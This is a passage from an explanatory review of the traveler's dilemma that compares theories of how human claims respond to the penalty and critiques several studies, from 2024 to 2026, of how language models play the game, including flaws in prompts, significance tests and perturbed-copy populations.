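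Halpern and Pass point out that 97 was also the most profitable claim in the tournament among game theorists. It earned an average of 85.09 dollars against everyone else's entries, compared with 3.92 for a claim of 2. The formula also fits later data well. It gives 91 and 31 for the penalties of 5 and 35 that Umbhauer's students faced, and their median claims were 87 and 35.

But a level-1 player, who assumes the opponent claims at random, would also claim 90 or 91 in the first of those games and 30 or 31 in the second. The Strasbourg medians therefore can't show whether people average over everything the opponent might do, as this theory says, or refuse to use probabilities, as the other says.

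### Hoping for cooperation, and weaker forms of dominance

Valerio Capraro's *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* starts from a different idea, that people are disposed to cooperate and ask how the game would go if the players acted as a team. In the version with claims from 180 to 300, a team would claim 300 each. The player then considers how likely her partner is to defect, by weighing the partner's temptation against the risk. The temptation is the R − 1 that the partner would gain by claiming 299. The risk is that the player claims 298, which would leave the partner R + 2 worse off than under cooperation. Capraro sets the probability of defection at the temptation divided by the sum of the two amounts, (R − 1) / (2R + 1), and assumes that a player whose partner defects could get as little as 300 − 2R.

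At a penalty of 5, the probability of defection is 4/11 and the cooperative plan is worth about 296.4. This is more than the 180 each player would get in equilibrium, so the players aim for outcomes worth at least 296.4, and the model predicts a mixture of 296 and 297. At a penalty of 180, the plan is worth only about 121, less than the equilibrium payoff of 180 they can get for certain, so the model predicts the equilibrium claim.

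Capraro stresses that the model has no free parameters, whereas quantal response equilibrium has one, λ. That makes the model's success at both penalties more impressive, although its low-penalty prediction is closer to the average of 295 that Capraro cites than to the 280 that Goeree and Holt reported. Capraro also acknowledges that many other formulas for the probability of defection would have been reasonable.

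Other theorists have reconsidered the elimination argument itself. Standard weak dominance depends only on whether one claim is ever worse than another, not on how much worse. *Fuzzy weak dominance*, which Jesse Roberts proposed in 2021, treats dominance as a matter of degree. In Basu's game, claiming 98 instead of 99 earns 1 dollar less against an opponent who claims 100, R − 1 dollars more against one who claims 99, and R dollars more against one who claims 98. With a penalty of 2, the gains are 1 and 2 dollars, similar in size to the possible loss, but with a penalty of 50 they are 49 and 50 dollars. On this approach, the case for eliminating claims near the top of the range is weak when the penalty is small, so claims should stay high, but it gets much stronger as the penalty grows, so claims should fall toward the minimum. Roberts and colleagues later used the idea to interpret language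 models.

In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) use only the order of payoffs, not their size. Their players settle for any of their best few replies, such as one of the top four, and they report that this agrees well with existing evidence on the traveler's dilemma. The penalty still matters because it changes how many replies are better than a player's current claim. If both players claim 100 and the penalty is 2, only one other claim, 99, would have earned either of them more. If the penalty is 35, 34 claims would have. A player who is content with a top-four reply can therefore stay at 100 when the penalty is 2, but not when it is 35.

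### Changing only one player's penalty

These theories predict lower claims when both players' penalties rise together, except for level-k reasoning that starts from the maximum or the midpoint. An experiment that raises both penalties together therefore does little to distinguish between the theories. Becchetti and colleagues instead varied the player's own bonus and penalty independently of the other player's, giving four combinations of low and high.

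A player's own penalty changes her possible payoffs from each claim. The other player's penalty doesn't change her payoffs, so it can affect her choice only if she thinks about how the other player will respond to it. Equilibrium theory predicts that neither penalty will affect the players' claims.

Raising only the player's own penalty lowered claims by as much as raising both players' penalties. Raising the other player's penalty lowered claims only when the player's own penalty was low.

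This favors explanations in which people are unsure what the other player will do and respond to the penalty they themselves face. A level-1 player who starts from random play does that, as does a player who minimizes regret only once. Further steps of reasoning make the prediction worse. A level-2 player who starts from random play expects the opponent to claim about twice the opponent's own penalty below the maximum, and undercuts that claim, so her own penalty doesn't affect what she claims. Halpern and Pass's procedure, which repeats the regret minimization, also gives her own penalty too little weight. With claims from 2 to 100, she should claim 89 if her penalty is 35 and her opponent's is 5, and 91 if both penalties are 5.

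Becchetti and colleagues also found that when the two penalties differed, the claims people expected didn't match the claims people made. That counts against quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices but assumes that beliefs are correct. Capraro's model covers only symmetric games, so it doesn't apply here. The other player's incentives did matter when a player's own penalty was low, so perhaps people consider them only when their own risk is small enough not to distract them.

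They attribute most of the change in choices to risk aversion, and the example at the start of this section shows how that could work. At a penalty of 80, a claim of 119 has the highest expected payoff, but it pays nothing if the other player claims 80. A claim of 80 always pays at least 80, and its expected payoff is only 9.25 lower, so a cautious player might well choose it. At a penalty of 5, a claim of 199 pays at least 75, barely less than the 80 guaranteed by claiming 80, so caution gives a player almost no reason to claim less.

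### Where the predictions part

"Human-like reasoning" about the penalty could therefore mean any of several processes: averaging over the opponent's possible claims, noisy choice with accurate beliefs, avoidance of regret, hope of cooperation, or plain caution. People in the same experiment also seem to use different ones. For the Virginia range of 80 to 200, the theories give these claims:

| Theory | R = 5 | R = 25 | R = 50 | R = 80 |
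|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, starting from the maximum | 199 | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| Level 1, starting from random play | 190–191 | 150–151 | 100–101 | 80 |
| Iterated regret minimization | 191 | 151 | 101 | 80 |
| Capraro's cooperation model | 196–197 | 176–177 | 151–152 | 121–122 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 0.1 (mean) | 181 | 137 | 98 | 89 |

At a penalty of 5, all the figures in the table are within 18 cents of each other. At 50, the predictions that change with the penalty are more than 50 cents apart, because Capraro's falls by about 1 cent for each cent of penalty and the regret prediction falls by 2. Most of the theories make similar predictions for a study that compares one very low penalty with one moderately higher one. Even at 80, the Virginia averages don't show which theory is right, because first-round claims were close to Capraro's figure and later claims were close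 to the equilibrium.

Paying players two cents for every cent they earn in the game should also help distinguish the theories. Regret minimization and both versions of level-k predict the same claims as before, since every payoff doubles. In quantal response equilibrium, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so choices should become more precise. Asking players what they expect the other player to claim would test the belief-based theories more directly than average claims do.

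Another approach is to find a closely related game in which the theories disagree. Pradelski and Tarbush start from the 11–20 game, in which two players each request from 11 to 20 shekels, receive what they asked for, and get 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than the other. Quantal response equilibrium and satisficing equilibrium both correctly predict that people make high requests. Pradelski and Tarbush then construct a game with the same best replies but different payoffs. Each of two brothers writes a number from one to ten and receives that many dreidels. The one with the lower number gets 12 extra, and if the numbers match, both get double. Satisficing players who accept their second-best reply should both write ten, while quantal response equilibrium predicts low numbers or a wide spread.

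## What did the first study of language models and the penalty measure?

Roberts and colleagues describe their study as the first to test language models on the traveler's dilemma. They compared how favorably each model rated two claims, 99 and 100, once with a penalty of 2 dollars and once with a penalty of 20. Theories of human play predict which number a player will claim, but the study did not ask the models for a number. Roberts and colleagues posted a first version in April 2024 and presented the published version at a workshop on language-model agents in Vienna in July 2025.

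At the higher penalty, two of the models shifted toward 99. How closely this resembles the human penalty effect depends on how the researchers obtained the ratings and what the prompts contained.

### Screening the models

Roberts and colleagues started with 19 openly available models, ranging from under 100 million to over 10 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). Before running any game, they checked whether each model favored options with higher stated values. A typical prompt gave option A1 a value of 5 points, A2 a value of 10 and A3 a value of 20, and ended with the words "A1 is". They measured the probability that the model assigned to "best" as the next word, then did the same for A2 and A3.

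A model passed if the correlation between the probability of "best" and the number of points was at least 0.3. To rule out bias toward a particular label or position, the researchers used all 36 combinations of label order and point values, for 108 measurements per model. They also repeated the test with the word "worst", whose probability should fall as the points rise.

Solar, Mistral, Gemma, Llama-2 and Phi-2 passed the screen with "best", but Phi-2 failed it with "worst", so the other four went on to the games. Larger models generally did better, while smaller ones responded more to superficial features such as the labels.

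Researchers more often measure preferences by comparing the probabilities of the option labels. But a model may give "A" a higher probability than "B" whatever the question is. Roberts and colleagues avoided comparing different words by measuring the probability of the same word, "best", after each option.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), found that this only partly solves the problem. It used a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, rearranged so that one of the four labels never marked the right answer. With the "best" measure, Mistral scored 11% when the answer was never A, and 30% to 34% when it was never B, C or D. Solar's corresponding scores were 11% and 32% to 36%. Both models therefore still strongly favored the option labeled A.

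The measure also detected less of Solar's knowledge. On the ordinary version of the exam, Solar scored 56% when the researchers compared label probabilities and 37% when they compared the probabilities of "best". Guessing would score 25%.

In the traveler's dilemma, Roberts and colleagues swapped the labels so that each claim was sometimes option A and sometimes option B. This keeps a bias toward A from favoring one claim on average. But swapping the labels also adds scatter to the ratings, which can make a small difference between the claims harder to detect.

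### Fifty perturbed copies

Given the same prompt, a model always assigns the same probabilities, so repeating the prompt gives no variation to analyze statistically. To create variation, Roberts and colleagues made 50 slightly damaged copies of each model with PopulationLM, a tool that Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*.

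The tool makes each copy of a network by switching off a random selection of its units, a technique called *dropout*. The 2023 paper recommends switching off 10% of them. Each copy keeps the same units switched off from one prompt to the next, so researchers can compare its answers to different prompts.

A behavior that depends on only a few units should disappear in many of the copies, while one that many units support should survive in most. Roberts and colleagues call a model *brittle* if the original favors higher-valued options but its copies tend not to. They found that Gemma and Llama-2 were brittle and that Solar and Mistral were stable.

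The paper's results table contradicts this. Its "Stable" column has check marks for Gemma and Llama-2 and crosses for Solar and Mistral, though the caption calls Solar and Mistral stable. The marks for these four models would match the text if the heading were "brittle", so the heading is probably wrong. The discrepancy matters because the paper's conclusion about human-like play covers only the stable models.

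Fifty copies of a model are also very different from 50 people. In the 2023 paper, the researchers don't claim that such a population approximates a group of humans, and they say they don't know how closely it might. They chose 50 to balance statistical reliability against the amount of computing required.

### From two words to a preference

For each penalty, the researchers measured the probability of "best" after each claim in all 50 copies, and then the probability of "worst". They ran a Wilcoxon test on each word. This test uses the ranks of the measurements to judge whether one set tends to be higher than the other. A higher probability of "best" after 99 counts in favor of 99, and so does a higher probability of "worst" after 100. The two tests combine like this:

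| Test with "best" | Test with "worst" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| favors 99 | favors 99 | strong preference for 99 |
| favors 99 | not significant | partial preference for 99 |
| not significant | favors 99 | partial preference for 99 |
| not significant | not significant | indifference |
| favors 99 | favors 100 | indifference |
| favors 100 | favors 99 | indifference |

The same rules apply to preferences for 100.

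"Indifference" therefore covers two situations. Usually, it means that neither test found a significant difference. But a model would also count as indifferent if its copies gave both "best" and "worst" a higher probability after 99 than after 100, even though both tests had found a difference.

It is unclear which Wilcoxon test the researchers ran. They name the rank-sum test, which is for two separate groups, but they describe the responses as paired, since each copy rated both claims. The usual Wilcoxon test for pairs is the signed-rank test. If they did use the rank-sum test, it ignored the pairing, so variation between copies could have hidden a small difference in favor of 99 that nearly every copy shared.

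### What the models did

Solar and Mistral were both indifferent between 99 and 100 at a penalty of 2 and showed a partial preference for 99 at a penalty of 20. The published text doesn't describe how the two brittle models, Llama-2 and Gemma, responded to either penalty.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that stable models that favor higher-valued options tend to have a human-like preference for cooperation in this game, including sensitivity to the penalty. But only two models, Mistral and Solar, support that conclusion, and Solar was built from Mistral. Its developers started with Mistral's trained weights, added more layers and trained the result further. Two unrelated models with the same pattern would be better evidence.

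The change may also be small. A partial preference requires only one of the two tests to favor 99, so a move from indifference to a partial preference could mean that a single test crossed the threshold for significance. The written results give the classifications but not the size of the differences behind them.

### The payments were in the prompt

The bigger problem is with the prompts, which the published version prints in full. They describe an airline that has broken two travelers' vases, and they explain how the penalty works. They then list what each of the two claims is likely to pay:

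| | Prompt with penalty 2 | Prompt with penalty 20 | Correct figures for penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed claims | 2 to 100 | 20 to 100 | |
| Claim 100: likely payment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claim 100: less likely payments | 0 to 97 | 0 to 77 | 0 to 79 |
| Claim 99: likely payment | 101 | 119 | 119 |
| Claim 99: less likely payments | 99, or 0 to 96 | 99, or 0 to 76 | 99, or 0 to 78 |

Each prompt ends with the statement "You prefer options that will get the most money" and then the start of a sentence about one of the options.

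A model can respond to these prompts without reasoning about the other traveler. If it simply favors the option with the larger stated payment, it should lean slightly toward 99 at a penalty of 2 and much more strongly at a penalty of 20. Comparing payments alone would therefore produce the shift that Solar and Mistral showed.

The screening makes this explanation more likely. Solar and Mistral qualified for the experiment because they gave "best" a higher probability after options listed with more points, so they probably respond to the difference between 119 and 100. Their indifference between 101 and 100 is not surprising, because the values in the screening test were much further apart, at 5, 10 and 20.

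The researchers had already decided for the model that the other traveler would probably claim 100, and forming that expectation is a large part of the strategic problem. The prompts also spelled out the likely payments, but a good strategic reasoner would have worked those out anyway from that expectation.

### Why the advantage of 99 grows with the penalty

The result would be ambiguous even if a model did form its own expectations. Suppose a player thinks the other traveler will claim 100 with probability p(100) and 99 with probability p(99). The gain from claiming 99 instead of 100 depends on what the other traveler does:

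- If the other traveler claims 100, a claim of 99 earns 99 + R and a claim of 100 earns 100, so the gain is R − 1.
- If the other traveler claims 99, a claim of 99 earns 99 and a claim of 100 earns 99 − R, so the gain is R.
- If the other traveler claims 98 or less, both claims earn the other traveler's number minus R, so the gain is zero.

The expected advantage of 99 is therefore:

p(100)(R − 1) + p(99)R

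Each dollar added to the penalty raises the expected advantage of claiming 99 over 100 by p(100) + p(99). A higher penalty therefore makes 99 look better relative to 100, as long as the player thinks the other traveler might claim 99 or 100 and doesn't change that belief as the penalty rises.

If a player thinks the other player has an 80% chance of claiming 100 and a 10% chance of claiming 99, then claiming 99 earns an average of 1 dollar more than claiming 100 when the penalty is 2, and 17.20 dollars more when it is 20. The advantage is much smaller if the player thinks every allowed claim is equally likely, but it still grows, from about 3 cents in the first prompt to 48 cents in the second.

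Beliefs about the other player's claim might also change with the penalty, since people make fewer very high claims when the penalty is large. In the Strasbourg class, at a penalty of 5, 29% of the students claimed 100 and another 12% claimed between 95 and 99, so the advantage of claiming 99 rather than 100 against a random classmate was between 1.16 and 1.76 dollars. At a penalty of 35, only about a tenth claimed 99 or 100, but the advantage was still larger, at roughly 3.40 dollars.

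A perfect payoff maximizer would favor 99 at both penalties, because 99 has an advantage even at a penalty of 2. Ordinary noise is enough to explain Solar and Mistral's indifference at the low penalty. Under the noisy choice formula from quantal response equilibrium, with a precision λ of 0.1, a chooser that compares only the two likely payments would pick 99 about 52% of the time when the payments were 101 and 100, and about 87% of the time when they were 119 and 100. In a small experiment, it could easily look indifferent at the low penalty and not at the high one.

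In an independent study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked three models, including a later version of Mistral, which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Mistral was right about 75% of the time, and the absolute gap between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did. This fits a model that is barely sensitive to a gap of 1 dollar but is sensitive to a gap of 19. The support is weak because the task was different and the ratio between the payments also grows with the penalty.

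Roberts and colleagues offer another explanation, fuzzy weak dominance, in which the case for eliminating 100 is weak when the penalty is small. But their data can't distinguish this from payoff comparison, because both predict a stronger preference for 99 at the higher penalty.

### Other differences between the two prompts

The lowest allowed claim rose along with the penalty, from 2 to 20, presumably so that no payment could be negative. This moved the equilibrium claim from 2 to 20 and cut the range of claims from 98 to 80. The relative penalty rose from 2% to 25%. In most of the human experiments, the range stayed fixed while the penalty changed.

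The errors in the high-penalty prompt look like an arithmetic slip. When the penalty is 2, a player who claims 100 and is undercut gets at most 97, which is the other traveler's 99 minus 2. The prompt's figure of 77 is 97 − 20, but the correct figure is 99 − 20, or 79. The same slip gives 76 instead of 78 for a claim of 99. Both figures are too low by 2, so the errors don't obviously favor either claim. But a model that worked out the payoffs from the rules would find that its figures didn't match the prompt's.

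Both printed prompts also describe the claim of 100 first. Roberts and colleagues mention swapping the labels in this experiment, but they don't mention swapping the order of the descriptions. If they kept the order fixed, a bias toward the first or last option could have raised or lowered the ratings of 99 at both penalties. That bias couldn't by itself explain why the ratings changed with the penalty, unless the bias changed with it too.

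Three more prompts would have helped to separate these explanations. The first could drop the game and ask the model to rate an option that will probably pay 101 dollars against one that will probably pay 100, and then 119 against 100. If the ratings shifted by the same amount as before, the game itself would have had no effect on the shift. The second could explain the rules at each penalty but leave out the list of likely payments, so that the model had to work them out. The third could keep the lowest claim at 20 in both conditions.

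### The researchers' defense of their method

Roberts and colleagues were more careful than many researchers who run studies of this kind. They measured the same word after both claims, swapped the labels, checked positive and negative words separately, and discounted behavior that disappeared in slightly altered copies of a model. These precautions make it less likely that the shift toward 99 was an accident of wording or a quirk of a few units in the network. They also published their code.

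But none of them addresses payoff comparison. The payment of 119 dollars goes with the claim of 99 whichever label that claim has. A tendency to favor larger numbers could also be as stable across perturbed copies as a tendency to reason about another player, and the screening for stable models was designed to find stable tendencies.

The researchers say the tests show human-like preferences only in "specific contexts", and that the same models probably have distinctly non-human preferences in some other circumstances. They acknowledge that perturbing the models doesn't guarantee that a different framing would give the same result, and that preferences learned from human text may reflect only the people who produced it. They don't discuss whether the printed payments could have caused the penalty effect.

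### Does a non-significant test show indifference?

The claim that Solar and Mistral were indifferent at a penalty of 2 rests on tests that failed to find a preference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* why this inference is a mistake. A test can fail because there is no meaningful difference, or because the data are too few or too scattered to reveal one. The second is a serious possibility here, because the likely payments differed by only 1 dollar and swapping the labels added scatter to an already noisy measure.

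Tomek and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test* for showing that two things are practically the same. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, which here might be one percentage point in the probability of "best". Two tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference, one in each direction. The researcher can conclude that any difference is too small to matter only if both tests succeed. Roberts and colleagues don't report such a test, so "no clear preference" would describe their low-penalty result better than "indifference".

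In the 2023 paper on the perturbed copies, Roberts and colleagues argue that a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, is "less important" in research on models' behavior because missing an effect is unlikely to do any harm. That may be reasonable when a study is looking for an effect. But half of the finding here is that the model showed no preference at the low penalty, so missing a real preference would make the model look more human-like than it is.

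The comparison between the penalties has a related weakness. The preference for 99 was significant at a penalty of 20 and not at 2, but this difference in significance doesn't show that the penalty mattered. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this inference as a mistake. In one of its examples, two groups of 20 have the same average change, but when they are tested separately, only the first group's change is significant, because the second group's results are more scattered.

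Roberts and colleagues needed a single test of the change. If they used the same copies at both penalties, they could have calculated how much each copy's rating of 99 over 100 rose between the two prompts and tested whether the average increase was greater than zero. This test might well have found an increase, given how far apart the likely payments were at the higher penalty. It would also have estimated the size of the effect, which is more useful for a comparison with people than a switch from "indifferent" to "partial preference".

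That switch also depends on the number of copies. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) points out that researchers can make any true difference statistically significant by drawing more runs of a model. The same is true of perturbed copies. If Solar's copies had even a slight tendency to favor 99 at a penalty of 2, a test with enough copies would detect it, and Solar would no longer count as indifferent even though the model itself hadn't changed.

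The 50 copies also don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence about language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from separate participants inflates the effective sample size. Perturbed copies vary more than repeated answers do, but all 50 come from the same trained network. They can show that Mistral's response persists under small perturbations, but not that other models would respond the same way.

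### A difference of one dollar

The largest change that Roberts and colleagues could have observed was 1 dollar, from 100 to 99. Even a strong and well-measured shift of that size would be much smaller than the human penalty effect. In Strasbourg, the mean claim fell by 37. According to the summary in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), most claims in Goeree and Holt's experiment were near the top of the range at the low penalty and near the bottom at the high one.

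The experiment was meant to test whether models treat 100 as dominated, so comparing 99 with 100 made sense. Eliminating 100 is the first step of the argument that leads down to the equilibrium. But a preference for 99 over 100 doesn't show that a player would go any further. The experiment didn't compare 99 with lower claims such as 98 or 50, so a model that favored 99 over 100 at the high penalty might also favor it over every lower claim.

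The two options, 99 and 100, also left out most of the claims people make when the penalty is large. At a penalty of 35, about nine in ten of the Strasbourg students claimed less than 99. A player who expected others to behave like that would also want to claim much less, but could only choose whichever of the two options it disliked less, even if it would rather claim 50.

Researchers could create a human benchmark for this choice by showing people the same list of likely payments and asking them to pick between 99 and 100 at penalties of 2 and 20. Many people would probably choose 99 more often at the higher penalty, because 119 dollars is a lot more than 100. To compare a model's response with existing human results, researchers need to let the model name any claim in the range.

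## Do newer language models lower their claims when the penalty rises?

Four papers from 2026 let language models choose among more than two claims, which makes their answers easier to compare with people's. Only one varied the penalty, and it tested small models that played the same partner for 200 rounds. The other three tested mostly larger models, but each kept the penalty fixed.

### Small models over 200 rounds

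*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how post-training changes cooperation. The study tested seven families of openly available models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three checkpoints (saved versions): the base model, the model after training on demonstrations of good answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Two copies of the same checkpoint played each other.

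The lowest claim was always 2, and there were 8, 16, 32 or 64 allowed claims. For a game with K claims, the researchers set the penalty at

R = 1 + τ(K − 1)

where τ was 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Undercutting a matching claim by 1 gains R − 1, so τ is that gain as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest claims. With 64 claims, the penalty ran from about 2.6 to 13.6, but with 8 claims it only ran from about 1.2 to 2.4. It was always above 1, so the equilibrium claim was 2 in all 16 versions of the game.

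The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and told the models to maximize their points over the long run. Each player could see up to 40 past rounds, and wrote out a rationale before choosing. On a scale where 0 is the lowest allowed claim and 100 the highest, the average claims were:

| Training stage | τ = 0.025 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 |
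| After demonstrations | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| After preferences or rewards | 62.6 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 |

No row changes by more than about 2 points between the lowest penalty and the highest, although the relative penalty, averaged over the four ranges of claims, rose from about 9% to 26%. On a straight line between Umbhauer's results for penalties of 5 and 35, people's one-shot claims would fall from about 73 to 51 on this scale over the same increase.

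Claims also stayed mostly flat within each model family, so the flat averages are not mainly the result of opposite changes cancelling out. The clearest exception is the OLMo-3 base model, whose claims fell from 90.1 to 76.4, mostly at the highest penalty. Without OLMo-3, the base models' average claim would have risen slightly.

After preference or reward training, models may lower their claims slightly when the penalty rises. The fitted trend falls in six of the seven model families, usually by about 2 points. This is weak evidence, because if upward and downward trends were equally likely, at least six of the seven would fall about one time in 16.

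One family starts from Mistral 7B. This base model's average claim stayed between 31.4 and 32.4 at all four penalties, even though a closely related Mistral model was one of the two that shifted toward 99 in Roberts and colleagues' study.

### What the base models may have been doing

The differences between models were far larger than any response to the penalty. SmolLM2's base model averaged about 4 on the 100-point scale, and OLMo-3 averaged about 98 after training on demonstrations.

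SmolLM2's base model scored 4 in the traveler's dilemma, but it chose the cooperative option more than 99% of the time in five other games. It may have nearly always picked the first option, which is a simpler explanation than undercutting. This would produce both results if the prompts listed the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma and the cooperative option first in the other games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the options in that order, and Liu and colleagues followed its prompts in some other respects.

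If so, part of the apparent rise in claims after post-training may just be a weaker preference for the first label. That preference would also help explain why the base models ignored the penalty. Shuffling the labels would have tested this.

### Why repeated play weakens the comparison

A careful player who faces the same partner for many rounds has little reason to respond to the penalty. If both players claim the maximum in every round, undercutting by 1 gains τ(K − 1) once, at most a fifth of the range. If the partner responds by claiming 2 from then on, the player loses the whole range in every later round, and a 99% chance of continuing means an average of 99 more rounds. The possible loss is so much larger than the gain that raising τ from 0.025 to 0.2 should hardly matter.

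The human experiments avoided this by having people play once or change partners every round. So flat claims in *COOPSHIFT* don't show that the same models would ignore the penalty in a one-shot game.

But the models don't seem to have been reasoning about the future in this way. In a separate test, the researchers gave them scripted records of past rounds, or no records, and asked for a single decision. The average claim was 53.2 when the prompt described the round as the last one and 40.7 when it described a 99% chance of another. A player who thought about retaliation would be expected to claim more when another round was likely, but the models claimed less at all three training stages. The gap was widest, at 17.9 points, after preference or reward training. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they mentioned long-run points, so the chance of another round may not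 be the only cause.

The same models did respond to payoffs in some other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost. As that cost rose from an eighth of the benefit to seven-eighths, volunteering fell by about 13 points among the models trained on preferences or rewards. However, this change in the cost was much wider than the change in the penalty in the traveler's dilemma.

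Liu and colleagues also collected 20 one-shot claims from each checkpoint in every version of the game. These would make the fairest comparison with people, but the paper reports only that models trained on preferences or rewards claimed 2.5 points more on average than those trained only on demonstrations. That difference does not show whether either group responded to the penalty.

### Four claims and a large penalty

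Tewolde and colleagues tested more capable models in a much smaller game. The allowed claims were 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the penalty was 2. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. (The researchers believed they were the first to try the game on AI agents, although Roberts and colleagues had posted their study two years earlier.)

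The prompt told each model to maximize its own points. It didn't name the game or mention travelers, and it labeled the claims with codes such as A0. Each model answered with a percentage for every claim, and the researchers drew the actual claim from those percentages. A player's payoffs were:

| Own claim | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 |
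| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.00 |

The study covered four one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models chose the uncooperative option in nearly every case, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool.

In the traveler's dilemma alone, the average payoff was 2.19, compared with 2 if everyone had claimed 2 and 5 if everyone had claimed 5. Since two players together always receive twice the lower claim, the average payoff equals the average lower claim. Pairs in which both players claimed more than 2 must therefore have been rare.

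GPT-4o earned an average of 1.56. A player who always claims 2 can't earn less than 2, so GPT-4o must sometimes have claimed more than 2 and incurred the penalty.

At least one of the five newer models must sometimes have claimed more than 2, because Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 2.58 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.44. If all five had always claimed 2, each would have earned 2 against the other newer models and against copies of itself, and at most 4 against GPT-4o, for an average of no more than 2.33. The researchers ran each pairing only three times, so a few unusual claims could account for the higher averages.

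### Are claims of 2 unlike human play?

A claim of 2 is much less surprising in this game than in Basu's version, because the relative penalty here is two-thirds, and people also claim low at about that level. People in Virginia started about a third of the way up the range, equivalent to a claim of 3 here, and ended close to the bottom, as did the students in Toulouse. The models therefore claimed less than people do on their first try, but about as much as people with some experience.

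A claim of 2 also reveals little about how a model reached it. If the other player is equally likely to make any claim, 2 has the highest average payoff (see the last column of the payoff table). A player who takes one step of reasoning from random play would choose it, and so would a player who follows iterated regret minimization. These are two of the theories that predict high claims when the penalty is small. Capraro's cooperation model, another of these theories, predicts claims near the top here because it assigns the cooperative plan a value of 4.2 points.

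To separate the theories, researchers would need to repeat the game with a penalty that is low relative to the range of claims. A game with only four whole-number claims, from 2 to 5, doesn't allow this, because the penalty has to exceed 1 for 2 to be the only equilibrium, and 1 is already a third of the range. People usually claim close to the maximum when the penalty is 2% to 8% of the range, so testing at those levels requires a wider range.

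A model's claims would be most informative at these levels. If GPT-5.2 claimed 2 in Basu's original game, it would be playing the equilibrium, whereas most game theorists claimed 95 or more. If it claimed 97 there and 2 here, it would show a penalty effect at least as large as people's. Either result would be compatible with what Tewolde and colleagues found.

Their other experiments at least show that the models could claim more when doing so earned them more. When the same pairs played repeatedly, the average payoff rose from 2.19 to 3.08. It reached 4.00 when the models could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan both could see, and 4.13 when they could agree on payments that depended on their claims. These changes alter the incentives far more than changing the penalty would.

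### The reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. They had GPT-5.2 identify which of 15 possible justifications each text contained, such as maximizing one's own payoff, playing an equilibrium, trusting the other player or avoiding risk. A text could contain several. The version of Gemini that answered without reasoning had no text to examine.

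Across the games, the most common justifications were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. In the one-shot games, almost no answers mentioned trust or the welfare of both players, apart from a few by Gemini with reasoning.

This fits the low claims, but it is weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it may seem. The prompt told the models to maximize their own points, so the most common justification came from the prompt. A model could mention equilibrium because it worked through the payoffs, or because texts about games like this one usually discuss it. The judge recorded only whether an idea was present, not whether the model had derived the answer correctly or would have chosen differently without that idea.

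GPT-4o sometimes made choices that didn't fit its own reasoning. It recognized that one option was dominant but still spread its probability over several options to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in games like rock-paper-scissors, but it has no value when one option is dominant.

### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the same game with claims from 2 to 5 and a penalty of 2. They told each model how similar, as a percentage, the other player's decision-making was to its own. The idea is that a player who expects a near-copy to reach the same conclusion might claim 5, since both players earn more when both claim 5 than when both claim 2.

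Gemma 4 made high claims only when told the other player was 100% similar, and then only about 60% of the time. GPT 5.4 mini claimed 2 between 50% and 70% of the time regardless of the similarity score, even though it always defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even at this large relative penalty, GPT 5.4 mini, a recent model, didn't always make the equilibrium claim. The researchers interpret its higher claims as attempts to undercut the other player, which is reasonable for a player who expects some high claims. A claim of 3 earns 1 point more than a claim of 2 if the other player claims 4 or 5, 1 point less if the other claims 3, and 2 points less if the other claims 2.

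Kundu and colleagues varied the payoffs only in the prisoner's dilemma. When they increased the benefit of the other player's cooperation, the similarity score at which Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 started cooperating almost every time fell from 60–80% to 10–30%. A drop is expected, because a smaller chance of matching is enough when mutual cooperation pays more. Recent models can evidently adjust to changed payoffs, at least when the prompt lists the payoff for every outcome of a two-option game.

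### Showing a model more of the past

Several of the researchers behind *COOPSHIFT* had earlier studied how the number of visible past rounds affects cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven models play each other for up to 500 rounds. In the traveler's dilemma, they counted the highest claim as cooperation. The cooperation rates were:

| Model | No past rounds visible | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
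|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 35% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 89% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | 42% | 3% |
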